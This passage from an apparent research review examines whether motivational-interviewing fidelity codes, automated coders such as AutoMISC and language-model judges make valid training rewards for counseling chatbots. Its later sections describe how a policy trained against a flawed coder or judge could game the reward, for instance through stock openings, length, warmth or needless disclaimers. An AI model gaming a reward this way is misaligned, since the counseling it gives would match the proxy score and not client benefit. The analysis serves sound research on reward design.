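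R:Q and %CR, the two summary scores that are easiest to compute, have the weakest links to client speech. R:Q has no detectable relation to the balance of client speech, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.02 to 0.07, makes a strong relation unlikely in sessions like these. Results varied across studies no more than chance would explain, so there was probably no group of studies in which R:Q mattered a great deal. The relation between %CR and the share of change talk is statistically significant, but the two have only 0.25% of their variation in common.

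The second step, from client talk to outcome, is also weak. The amount of change talk alone did not predict outcomes in either analysis, whereas more sustain talk predicted worse outcomes. The balance between the two correlated with outcomes at 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. If complex reflections affected behavior only by shifting this balance, the correlation between %CR and outcome would be the product of the correlations for the two steps, 0.05 × 0.16, or 0.008. Reflections may help in other ways, such as by keeping the client in treatment, but that would be a reason to reward them that doesn't depend on change talk.

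Romano and Peters (2016) read the evidence more favorably. In *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing*, they reviewed 37 studies and concluded that MI-consistent behavior makes change talk more likely and that change talk was consistently related to good outcomes. However, they did not pool effect sizes, and they relied on published data, which tend to favor positive results. Individual studies can also show much higher correlations than the average. Pirlott, Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion*, compared 21 firefighters who ate more fruit and vegetables after MI with 22 who did not. In the data that Magill and colleagues pooled, this study has a correlation of 0.61 for the first step and 0.33 for the second. But Pirlott and colleagues selected the firefighters by outcome, which can exaggerate a correlation.

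A finer code for client speech might predict outcomes better. In a preliminary meta-analysis, *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019) found that some subtypes of change and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others. Which subtypes matter may vary between groups of clients. The drug users Amrhein studied did better when their commitment grew, but the narrative review of alcohol interventions describes homeless adolescents whose commitment language did not predict outcomes. Their statements of reasons for change were associated with less substance use a month later, and their rare statements that they couldn't or didn't want to change strongly predicted less abstinence.

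### Adherence and competence in psychotherapy

Researchers studying other therapies have also asked whether adherence (whether therapists use the prescribed methods) and competence (how skillfully they use them) predict client change. The MITI's counts are closer to measures of adherence, and its global ratings are closer to measures of competence.

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, found almost no correlation between outcome and either therapist adherence (pooled r = 0.02) or competence (pooled r = 0.07), and neither result was significant. One possible explanation they offer is that adherence and competence play little part in whether symptoms improve, but they warn that the averages should be interpreted cautiously because results varied so much between studies.

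*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022), a larger analysis of 62 studies, found a somewhat stronger link for competence. Adherence again had no significant correlation with outcome (r = 0.06), but competence did (r = 0.17). The studies behind the competence figure treated patients as independent of one another. But each therapist sees several patients, and a therapist who scores high on competence may also be more likable or more experienced. In seven studies with 517 patients that took account of this, the correlation fell to 0.03. The confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, which includes 0.17, so the drop is not conclusive.

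Power and colleagues found a more consistent result for integrity, a combined measure of adherence, competence and how clearly the treatment differs from others. Its correlation with outcome was 0.15 in the simpler studies and 0.23 in those that accounted for differences between therapists. But each figure came from only three studies, and their definitions of integrity varied. In therapy with children and adolescents, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a small correlation between adherence and outcome, about 0.10, and none for competence.

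Competence seems to matter more in some treatments than in others. An earlier meta-analysis of seven studies of cognitive behavioral therapy found a correlation between competence and outcome of 0.24 across problems and 0.38 for depression. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) asked trained raters to score two videotaped sessions per patient on a scale written for that treatment. The scores predicted improvement as judged by other assessors, so a good process measure can carry information about outcomes. Power and colleagues' analysis is less encouraging for developers of MI chatbots, because it found a negative link between competence and outcome in addiction treatment. However, they did not test the difference between treatments directly, and the negative figure need not mean that skill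 does harm.

### Why these correlations can mislead

A counselor's score depends partly on the client. Imel, Baer and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual influence in therapist competence and adherence to motivational enhancement therapy*, studied a manualized form of MI in a large American trial with drug and alcohol users. Fidelity varied at least as much among one therapist's clients as between therapists. The client's motivation at the start of a session and days of substance use during treatment consistently predicted the therapist's score.

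Clients' influence on fidelity scores can bias the correlation between those scores and client change in either direction. Clients who are ready to change can inflate it, as in the causal Goodhart effect. Reluctant clients can lower it if counselors make a greater effort with them, because the counselors' best work then precedes poor outcomes. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* mentions role-plays with standardized patients as a way to hold the client constant. Reinforcement learning does something similar when it compares several replies to the same message. Holding the client constant makes the comparison of scores fairer, but it doesn't establish whether the higher-scoring reply helps, since a standardized patient has no real drinking problem to follow up.

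Trials also restrict the range of skill, because researchers select, train and monitor the therapists and few sessions are bad. In Magill and colleagues' studies, empathy averaged 4.3 out of 5 and MI spirit 4.2, and only two or three samples had low average ratings. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of therapy for anxious young people, every therapist's average was above the minimum for adequate work. A correlation shrinks when one measure hardly varies. If the true correlation across ordinary practice were 0.30 and the spread of skill in a trial were half as wide, the correlation in the trial would be about 0.16. The null results are therefore weak evidence that empathy and spirit don't matter, and Magill and colleagues recommend testing them outside trials.

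A correlation also measures how well a straight line fits, but the best amount of reflection may lie somewhere in the middle. Suppose the benefit to the client is 10 − 2(R:Q − 2)², where R:Q is the ratio of reflections to questions, so that the benefit peaks at a ratio of 2. Five sessions with ratios of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would give a correlation of zero, while four sessions with ratios of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 would give 0.96. At a ratio of 4, the benefit drops to 2, well below any session in either set. A developer who saw only the four sessions would have strong evidence for rewarding a higher ratio, but that reward would train the policy to go past the peak and leave clients worse off.

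The near-zero correlation for R:Q is compatible with such a curve, but equally with no effect at all. Evidence from another therapy suggests that a linear test can miss a relationship. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study of cognitive behavioral therapy by Branson and colleagues, in which competence had no linear effect on outcome, yet the most competent 10% of therapists had the best results and the least competent 10% had the worst. The competence measure may distinguish therapists at the extremes but barely separate the large group between them. These results don't show what happens when a counselor scores beyond the range of human counselors.

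### High scores and what clients missed

Interviews with patients can reveal what a high fidelity score doesn't measure. *A qualitative interview study of patient experiences of receiving motivational enhancement therapy* (Ingesson Hammarberg, Sundbye and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 15 people in Stockholm who had been treated for alcohol use disorder and whose goal was controlled drinking. Five therapists with 10 to 20 years of experience delivered the treatment, a four-session form of MI, and received regular feedback on their MITI scores.

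An outside team scored a random 10% of the trial's recorded sessions. The average scores passed all four "fair" thresholds in the MITI manual. The two scores based on counts also passed the "good" thresholds, with 60% of reflections complex and a reflection-to-question ratio of 3.3. The relational and technical scores, at 3.9 and 3.2, were below "good". The standard deviation of the reflection-to-question ratio was also 3.3, so a few sessions with very high ratios probably raised the mean, and some sessions may have fallen below the thresholds.

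The clients valued much of what MI is meant to offer. They described therapists who didn't judge them, and they were relieved to talk openly about something they had been hiding. Some came to feel that the problem was theirs to solve. One felt lost at first without guidelines but later appreciated having to find their own answers.

Other clients wanted concrete advice, examples of what had worked for other people, and an opinion on whether their plan was sensible, which the therapists rarely gave. One described a therapist who kept a distance and treated every choice as the client's own. Several found the encouragement overdone and would have liked to talk about what had gone wrong. One said, "everything is just so very positive, even though it's not". Clients who did receive specific advice found it helpful. In an earlier British trial cited in the study, clients named advice as useful significantly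 more often than their therapists did.

Autonomy statements and the first few affirmations raise the MITI summary scores, but the advice itself does not. Training a policy on the codes would therefore reward it for giving more of both, though these clients already received plenty.

The study can't establish how common the complaints are. All 15 clients had stayed in the trial until the 26-week follow-up, and the researchers did not link any client's remarks to that client's session scores. The clients also said they had decided to change, or had begun to, before treatment. If their drinking fell because of that decision, an observer could easily credit the therapists' reflections instead.

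### The case for the codes

Defenders of MI can argue that it works, however well its individual parts correlate with client change. Randomized trials assign clients by chance, so the MI group should not systematically contain more motivated clients. In 2014, Magill and colleagues summarized a review of four meta-analyses in which MI did better than no treatment and about as well as other active treatments across nine areas of behavior change. Effects were generally small to moderate and varied with the setting and the problem.

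However, such trials test the whole treatment, including the counselor's attention, the time spent talking about the problem and, in some versions, structured feedback, so they do not isolate the effect of an additional complex reflection. The finding that other treatments do about as well also suggests that clients can improve with counselors who would score poorly on the MITI.

A stronger defense is that the codes were never meant to rank good sessions against better ones. A measure can show whether counselors in a trial are delivering MI at all, even if it doesn't predict client outcomes among competent counselors. Similarly, a driving test can keep dangerous drivers off the road even if it doesn't predict which of those who pass will have fewer accidents.

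MI-inconsistent behavior (confrontations, warnings and unrequested advice) was rare in the pooled trials, but it was associated with more sustain talk, which was associated with worse outcomes. Magill and colleagues conclude that trainers and supervisors should identify and eliminate it. The correlations are small (0.16 and 0.19), and they do not prove that confrontation causes harm, because resistant clients may provoke confrontation. Even so, the case for penalizing confrontation is stronger than the case for rewarding an ever higher R:Q.

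### From human sessions to a trained model

The pooled correlations allow a rough estimate of how much training on %CR could improve client behavior. Suppose training raises a policy's %CR to three standard deviations above the human average. If the relationship stays linear that far out, the correlation of 0.05 predicts a share of change talk 0.15 standard deviations above average. The correlation of 0.16 between change talk and behavior then predicts an improvement of 0.024 standard deviations in the client's behavior, far too little for a client to notice.

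Even this estimate assumes that complex reflections cause the change talk, and that a policy's reflections are as accurate as those of the human counselors who scored well. Clients may be helped by the listening behind a counselor's reflections rather than by the wording, which a policy can learn without listening. A much higher correlation among human counselors would not remove this problem, because those counselors were not producing reflections for a reward.

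An experiment that raises fidelity gives better evidence than a correlation. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* reports a randomized trial at 29 youth clubs in the Los Angeles area, all of which ran an alcohol and drug prevention program delivered in an MI style. About half of the clubs also received manuals, training and continuing help. In the second year, observers rated these clubs higher on adherence and quality of delivery, but the young people's attitudes and intentions about alcohol, cigarettes and marijuana were no better than at the other clubs. Most of the young people had given healthy answers from the start, so there was little room for improvement. An earlier trial with the same design tested a program to prevent teen pregnancy, and there the support improved both fidelity and outcomes. A developer therefore can't assume that raising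 fidelity will improve outcomes, although the two can improve together.

Rewarding the client's speech instead of the counselor's would bring the proxy closer to the target, since the balance of change talk over sustain talk has at least some link with outcomes. Like the Softening Sustain Talk rating, it would also reward a policy for steering clients away from their doubts about change. Magill and colleagues warn counselors against avoiding sustain talk, even though it predicts worse outcomes, because exploring ambivalence is part of MI's purpose. The drinker would improve the score if he stopped mentioning that only beer quiets his mind, but he might still drink.

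## Studies of automated coders and language-model judges

The correlations between fidelity codes and client change are based on human coders' scores, but in training a machine assigns the scores. The reward is then a machine's estimate of a code that is itself a proxy for benefit to the client.

If an automated coder's errors are random, using it instead of a human coder only slightly weakens the correlation between %CR and the share of change talk. For example, if automated %CR correlates at 0.8 with human-coded %CR, that correlation would fall from 0.05 to 0.04. Errors that depend on wording are more dangerous, because the policy chooses the wording. An overall accuracy figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

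### How well human coders agree

Developers check an automated coder against human coders, so disagreement among the humans limits how well they can verify it. Researchers usually measure agreement with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than between coders. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything higher is excellent.

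In *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)*, Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016) found that trained coders reached good to excellent reliability, except on Emphasizing Autonomy and %CR. Stock phrases and guessed feelings can inflate both of these scores.

Agreement was more uneven in *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, where two coders used an earlier version. The ICC was 0.83 for counts of simple reflections and 0.63 for complex ones, but only 0.53 for ratings of empathy and 0.33 for MI spirit. Counts were not always more reliable than ratings, since the ICC for counts of non-adherent behavior was only 0.37. These figures describe the average of the two coders' scores, so a single coder would be less reliable. They also do not account for any constant difference between the coders, one of whom found 0.9 complex reflections per session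 and the other 0.4.

Agreement on session totals can also hide disagreement about individual sentences. Two coders may each count ten complex reflections in a session but mark different sentences. This matters little to a supervisor who wants a summary score, but a policy rewarded for every reply would get contradictory signals from the two coders.

### AutoMISC

*Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, describes AutoMISC, a program that codes both sides of an MI conversation with the MISC 2.5, using 19 counselor codes and 17 client codes. A language model first splits each turn into utterances, or single units of thought. With a second prompt, it sorts each counselor utterance into one of six broad groups, such as questions or simple reflections, and with a third it picks the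 exact code within that group. The model also receives a few preceding turns, because advice counts as MI-consistent only if the client has agreed to hear it, perhaps several turns earlier.

To test the program, four annotators coded ten conversations between smokers and MIBot, a chatbot that uses MI to encourage quitting. After the first five conversations, their agreement was too low on some codes, so they settled the differences with MI clinicians before coding the rest. The final reference set had 821 utterances, 580 of them from the chatbot. Ali describes the annotators as three undergraduates and a graduate student. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), an earlier paper on MIBot, describes a validation with the same number of utterances but lists two expert clinicians and two non-experts.

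The best version used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with three preceding turns as context. It matched the reference codes on 68% of counselor utterances and 76% of client utterances, or 70% overall. For the broad groups of codes, the published version of Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reports higher agreement, 82% for counselors and 88% for clients. But macro F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, was only 0.42 for the 19 counselor codes.

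For a single code, precision is the share of the program's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all codes. If a session has 95 reflections and 5 confrontations, a coder that marks everything as a reflection has an accuracy of 95%. Its F1 is 0.97 for reflections and 0 for confrontations, so its macro F1 is 0.49. AutoMISC has an accuracy of 68% but a macro F1 of 0.42 for a similar reason, since it does well on the most common codes and worse on many of the others.

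The test set held very few examples of bad counseling. AutoMISC itself rated 99% of MIBot's utterances as following MI standards. If the ten test conversations were typical, about six of their 580 chatbot utterances were MI-inconsistent, and the MISC divides such behavior among five codes, including warning and confronting. Six examples are too few to show whether AutoMISC recognizes confrontation, although penalizing confrontation is easier to justify than most other uses of the codes.

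A test on human sessions is more reassuring. Ali ran AutoMISC on 258 MI demonstrations from public websites and used its summary scores to predict whether experts had rated each one high or low in quality. The share of MI-consistent behavior alone predicted 87% of the ratings correctly, R:Q alone 70%, and the combined scores 86%. AutoMISC can therefore detect non-adherent counseling as a broad category, even if it confuses the individual codes.

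Sorting whole sessions into good and poor is easier than scoring replies for training. Mistakes on single utterances partly cancel over a session, and good and bad demonstrations differ widely. A training algorithm instead compares several replies from one model to the same client message, and most of them may be reasonable. A summary score near 99% for every conversation can't rank those replies.

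AutoMISC tends to mislabel neutral client speech as change talk. Ali compared its labels with those of MI practitioners on 133 other conversations. Of the 1,177 client turns that AutoMISC labeled change talk, the practitioners had labeled 703 change talk, 458 neutral and 16 sustain talk. Some of this excess arises because the two coding schemes differ and Ali resolved ties within a turn in favor of change talk. Still, a developer who used AutoMISC's count of change talk as a reward would be rewarding many neutral remarks, and a policy could learn to elicit more of them.

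The accuracy figures may also be somewhat inflated, because Ali revised the prompts by checking them against the same reference labels he later used to measure accuracy, and he reports the best of many configurations. Still, a macro F1 of 0.42 matches or exceeds the scores of earlier systems that had fewer codes to choose from, and models have improved since GPT-4.1. But a developer scoring many thousands of replies might prefer a small model to save money, and the two small open models Ali tested matched only 54% and 55% of the counselor codes.

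Some evidence links AutoMISC's client codes to change outside the conversation. Among 106 smokers, those whose speech moved further toward quitting during the chat tended to report a larger gain, one week later, in their confidence in quitting (r = 0.28). In a second group of 93, the correlation was 0.20 and just missed statistical significance. Both correlations are based on the client's speech, so they don't support using the counselor's codes as a training reward.

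### Stable scores that experts would not give

A developer can also ask a language model to rate a whole conversation instead of counting behaviors. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four such judges with 15 counseling experts on 18 Japanese conversations about problems at work. One language model played the counselor and another played the client. In six conversations, the counselor was GPT-4 Turbo with a minimal instruction. In the other twelve, GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus followed a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question.

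Each judge scored every conversation three times on the four global MITI ratings and on overall quality. Scores for Cultivating Change Talk, Partnership and Empathy were highly repeatable, with ICCs from 0.84 to 0.96. Scores for overall quality were less repeatable (0.51 to 0.82), and those for Softening Sustain Talk were the least repeatable (0.33 to 0.66).

Repeatability shows only that the judge applies the same standard each time. A judge that scored conversations by their politeness could return identical scores on every run and miss most of what counselors care about. Kiuchi and colleagues found something similar in the judges' explanations, which often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress toward a plan. The experts criticized the same counselors for being directive and for reflecting feelings only shallowly.

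All four judges rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale. The excess was not constant, as the average ratings of overall quality show. A constant excess would do no harm in group relative policy optimization, because if a judge adds 1.5 points to every reply, the group's average also rises by 1.5 and the advantages stay the same.

| Rater | GPT-4 Turbo, minimal prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
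|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

GPT-5.5 overrated the minimally prompted counselor by 2.2 points and the same model with the structured prompt by only 0.9, so it gave the higher rating to the version that the experts considered worse. Fable 5 also rated that version higher. Training on either judge's overall rating could therefore make a policy's counseling worse. Each average covers only six conversations, so the reversal may not hold in a larger sample. But on Cultivating Change Talk, Partnership and Empathy, every judge ranked the minimally prompted counselor last, as the experts did. Specific questions may therefore be a safer basis for a reward than an overall rating.

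A judge may rank groups of conversations correctly but be unable to rank the conversations within a group. GPT-5.5 gave the structured conversations an Empathy score of 4 in all 36 of its ratings, so a policy trained on those scores would have nothing to learn from.

The expert panel was also an imperfect standard. Kiuchi and colleagues did not train the experts to score alike, and the ICC for a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales. A judge's correlation with a rater can be at most about the square root of that rater's reliability, so even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.5 with one expert. Averaging the ratings of eight to ten experts per conversation raises the reliability to roughly 0.7 to 0.8, by the usual formula for averaged ratings, and the limit to between 0.8 and 0.9.

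Softening Sustain Talk was an exception. The ICC for one expert was only 0.03, so even the panel's average was unreliable. The simulated clients were compliant and rarely argued against change, so the judges' high scores may partly reflect the allowance Moyers and colleagues make for sessions without sustain talk.

### When clinicians disagree about a good reply

Better experts and clearer instructions may not remove the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 single replies from four language models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric with eight scales and practiced together for 90 minutes. Agreement was still poor on every scale, with ICCs from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and 0.204 for empathy.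 They disagreed more about replies to suicidal messages than about replies on attention deficit disorder, where the guidelines are less prescriptive.

Most of the disagreement on boundaries came from psychiatrists applying different standards. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 because they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. When the second gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. The average of 3 reflects neither view, and a policy trained on it could raise its reward by adding the reminder to every reply, even when the client doesn't need it.

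Some of this disagreement would matter less in training than the ICCs suggest. A strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply out of two, and preference data would not show the difference in strictness. The ICC also drops when the replies are of similar quality, as those from leading models may be. But the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness. The correlation between empathy and boundary ratings was 0.90 for one of them and 0.05 for another, so they disagreed about how closely the two qualities are related. Three psychiatrists are too few to establish how common such differences are in the profession.

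Raters can agree much more closely on a narrower question. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians used a rubric to judge only whether a chatbot handled suicide risk safely over a simulated conversation. They were generally consistent with one another, and a language-model judge using the same rubric usually agreed with them. This makes a safety check more promising than a broad quality rating as part of a reward, though the study tested existing chatbots and did not train any against the judge.

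### Length, style and self-preference

Language-model judges also have biases that a policy could exploit. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews research in which judges favored longer answers even when they were less clear or accurate, and notes that reward models share this preference. Emotional language, rich formatting and invented references can also sway judges. These tests used general tasks, so the size of each bias in counseling is unknown, but a policy could easily add warmth and length to a counseling reply.

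Some judges favor text from their own model. This matters when a developer trains a policy on scores from the model the policy started from, since the two may already share a style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines this self-preference in open-ended tasks and tries to reduce it by adjusting the style of the answers. Self-preference is hard to measure. A model may rate its own answer higher simply because the answer is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

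In the Japanese results, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both from Anthropic, rated Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about 0.4 and 0.6 points above GPT-4 Turbo with the same structured prompt, while the experts saw almost no difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also favored Claude 3 Opus by about 0.6 points, so a style that several judges like is a more likely explanation than self-preference. If so, switching to a judge from another company would not help.

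A judge's reliability may also depend on the language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges scored equivalent material inconsistently across languages, so a judge checked in English needs another check before it scores Japanese sessions.

### What changes once a policy trains against the coder

A coder's accuracy is an average over the replies in a test set, but training the dialogue model changes which replies occur. Suppose a stock opening appears in 1% of human counselors' replies, and the coder wrongly credits 90% of the replies that contain it and makes errors on 5% of all others. Its error rate on human transcripts is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. A developer would consider the resulting 94% accuracy good.

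Training then makes the opening more common. Once the policy uses it in 80% of replies, the error rate is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 73%, so the unchanged coder's accuracy has fallen from 94% to 27%. Reinforcement learning in effect searches for the coder's mistakes, and a test on human transcripts contains few of the mistakes it will find. AutoMISC's main test used a chatbot's text, which resembles a policy's output more closely, but nobody had trained that chatbot to score well on AutoMISC.

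Several kinds of error do little harm. Random variation between runs slows learning but does not bias the model toward any particular kind of reply, and a developer can reduce it by averaging several scores. Confusing open with closed questions makes no difference if the reward counts both the same. A judge's bias toward the first reply it is shown disappears if it scores each reply separately.

The policy can exploit a coder's error when its own wording reliably triggers that error. An early version of PAIR, a reflection scorer, did not take the client's words into account and overrated unrelated replies written in a reflective style. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues later corrected this in *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor Reflections*. The policy is also not penalized for a subtle confrontation that the coder misses. If the coder fails to recognize a rare but useful skill,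 the policy loses reward whenever it uses that skill and gradually stops using it.

Developers can look for such errors by having people recode samples of the policy's replies throughout training, especially the replies with the highest rewards. A growing gap between the automated and human scores would show that the policy is exploiting the automated coder. This check works best for codes that people can apply consistently, such as simple reflections. Human coders may disagree too much about autonomy statements, or about replies to a suicidal client, to reveal the gap.

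## Language-model counselors compared with human counselors on the codes

Developers who recode a model's replies during training learn little unless they know how the model counseled beforehand. Several studies provide such a baseline by coding conversations in which the language models had no training on the codes. In most of the studies, researchers told the models to act as counselors and compared the results with human sessions. These studies can show which high-scoring habits a model already has and which it would have to acquire, but not the Goodhart effects of rewarding a code, since none of the models were rewarded for one.

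### Many questions, few reflections

*CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) describes a counselor agent built entirely from prompts. Before each reply, the agent infers how ready the client is to change, looks for a topic that might motivate the client and selects one or two motivational interviewing (MI) techniques. The paper compares CAMI with simpler agents, including one that had only a description of MI in its prompt and another, DIIR, that followed written rules learned from good human sessions. Each agent ran on both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

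GPT-4o also played the clients, using 38 profiles from AnnoMI, a public set of counseling transcripts annotated by experts. Each agent held five conversations per profile. A classifier proposed codes for the counselor's speech, and GPT-4o chose the final codes.

| Counselor | R:Q | Open questions | %CR | MI-consistent share | Counselor's share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, high-quality sessions | 1.28 | 52% | 51% | 82% | 53% |
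| Humans, low-quality sessions | 0.34 | 16% | 14% | 41% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, plain MI prompt | 0.18 | 92% | 38% | 85% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, DIIR | 0.42 | 99% | 82% | 89% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, CAMI | 0.56 | 99% | 57% | 97% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, plain MI prompt | 0.34 | 34% | 13% | 55% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, DIIR | 0.97 | 77% | 72% | 85% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1, CAMI | 1.11 | 84% | 61% | 91% | 38% |

(The share of open questions is out of all questions. The MI-consistent share leaves out neutral replies.)

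Every agent had a lower R:Q than the good human counselors, even though the ratio is easy to inflate. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored below even the poor human sessions. Yang and colleagues read the conversations and found that almost every reply included a question to keep the session going. Since the MITI counts each code only once per reply, a model that asks a question every time can't exceed an R:Q of 1, however well it reflects.

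On other measures, the agents scored better than good human counselors. Nearly all of the GPT-4o agents' questions were open. When CAMI ran on GPT-4o, 97% of its classifiable behavior was MI-consistent, compared with 82% in the good human sessions. DIIR's reflections were complex 82% of the time, which Yang and colleagues suspect is overuse.

On the global ratings, however, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated the good human sessions above every agent on all four scales. For example, Partnership averaged 2.97 in those sessions and 2.58 for CAMI on GPT-4o. Ranked by MI-consistent share alone, GPT-4o with the plain prompt would place above the good human counselors, but its Partnership rating of 2.15 was lower than the poor counselors' 2.26.

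Three of the paper's co-authors, two with strong counseling credentials, rated sessions based on five client profiles and also placed CAMI between the poor and the good human counselors. They criticized it for asking too many questions, writing long replies and repeatedly reflecting the benefits of the client's problem behavior. %CR doesn't capture the last fault because it doesn't depend on what a reflection is about.

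The study also measured how often the simulated client ended the session more motivated to change. On both models, DIIR had a higher R:Q and %CR than an agent that only chose MI techniques before replying, but it succeeded less often (35% against 38% on GPT-4o, and 35% against 42% on Llama 3.1). CAMI had the highest success rate, at just over half, but success depended on finding the topic that mattered to the client, and CAMI was the only agent with a module for finding it. The result shows that a higher R:Q and %CR need not bring more success with these simulated clients, but it provides little evidence about real ones.

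### Why an earlier study found the opposite

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, found that models used more reflections than human counselors and usually asked fewer questions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. The models wrote single replies within real transcripts and also held whole conversations with simulated clients. The comparison set had 155 good and 104 poor motivational interviewing conversations by human counselors.

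GPT-4 reflected on the client's strengths in 39% of its utterances, against 13% for good human counselors. It asked about the client's experiences in 30%, against 49% for good counselors and 39% for poor ones. It offered solutions in 58%, against 21% for good counselors and 31% for poor ones. All four models offered solutions more often than the poor human counselors did.

Part of the disagreement with CAMI comes from the unit of coding. Suppose a model tells the drinker, "Work takes a lot out of you. Beer gives you some peace. You'd still like to cut down. What else has helped?" A coder who labels each sentence counts three reflections and one question. Under the MITI, which limits repeated codes, the coder counts one of each. If each reply gets only one code, the coder labels it a reflection or a question, depending on which part the coder considers more important.

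Chiu and colleagues allowed several labels per utterance and divided reflections into six kinds, so one sentence could count as a reflection on both needs and emotions. Dividing the total number of reflection labels by the total number of open-question labels gives about 3.4 for GPT-4 and about 1.3 for both the good and the poor human sessions, so this ratio wouldn't separate good counseling from bad. It isn't the R:Q defined in the MITI, but it shows how the same kind of reply can look rich in reflections under one coding scheme and not under another.

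The prompt also affects these counts. The prompt in this study asked the model to act as a professional therapist, with small changes for MI, whereas CAMI's prompts guide the model through MI techniques turn by turn. In a separate test, Chiu and colleagues added an instruction to focus more on questions that let clients express their experiences, and GPT-4's rate of such questions rose from 30% to 57%, above the human rate. A similar instruction to offer fewer solutions reduced its problem-solving from 48% to 27%. The baseline counts therefore reflect both the model and its prompt.

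Models also respond differently to the same prompt. The request for more questions had almost no effect on the larger Llama 2 model, which already asked about experiences as often as good human counselors. In the CAMI study, Llama 3.1 had about twice the R:Q of GPT-4o with the same agent design. The two studies differ in coding, prompts and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much each affects the results. Their classifiers also make many mistakes, and the one used by Chiu and colleagues reached a macro F1 of 0.58 on the 13 counselor behaviors.

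### Long replies and early advice

Newer models have kept some of these habits. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 on seven simulated help-seekers in acute distress. GPT-4.1 played the help-seekers, who were based on five personality profiles and had all just learned that a close relative has dementia. Each tested model had only its provider's default instructions and talked with all seven for up to ten turns per side. Another model, GPT-5.4, then scored the 28 conversations.

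| Model | Words per reply | Words per help-seeker's word | Premature problem-solving, per conversation | Relational score | Technical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 276 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

All four models talked more than they listened, and 89% of their replies exceeded 160 words. People in acute stress can take in less new information, so they may find a long reply hard to use even if every sentence is sensible. The models also tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation, and Mistral Medium did this far more than the others. The researchers had also expected the models to move past emotional disclosures without acknowledging them, but they hardly ever did.

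The study also reports an R:Q and a %CR for each model, but Fonseca and colleagues warn that neither is reliable. Their software gave each reply only one MITI code. It counted a reply with any complex reflection as complex and found no simple reflections. As a result, %CR was 100% for three models and 93% for the fourth. R:Q ranged from 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.79 for GPT-4.1, and was undefined in five of Mistral Medium's seven conversations because the software marked no questions. A reward computed this way would give 300-word replies that are mostly advice a nearly perfect score on complex reflections.

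The ranking by R:Q also conflicts with the ranking on a separate scale for crisis-support skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest R:Q but the highest score on that scale (31 of 36), while GPT-4.1 had the highest R:Q and scored 23. Given the coding problem, this is only weak evidence against the ratio itself, but a good reason to check how software computes a ratio before using it as a reward.

The models differed strongly on the relational score, but the study detected no reliable difference between them in how the help-seekers' distress changed. With seven help-seekers, it could easily have missed a difference. The judge also inferred distress from text written by GPT-4.1, and a calmer tone in that text may just have mirrored the tone of the replies.

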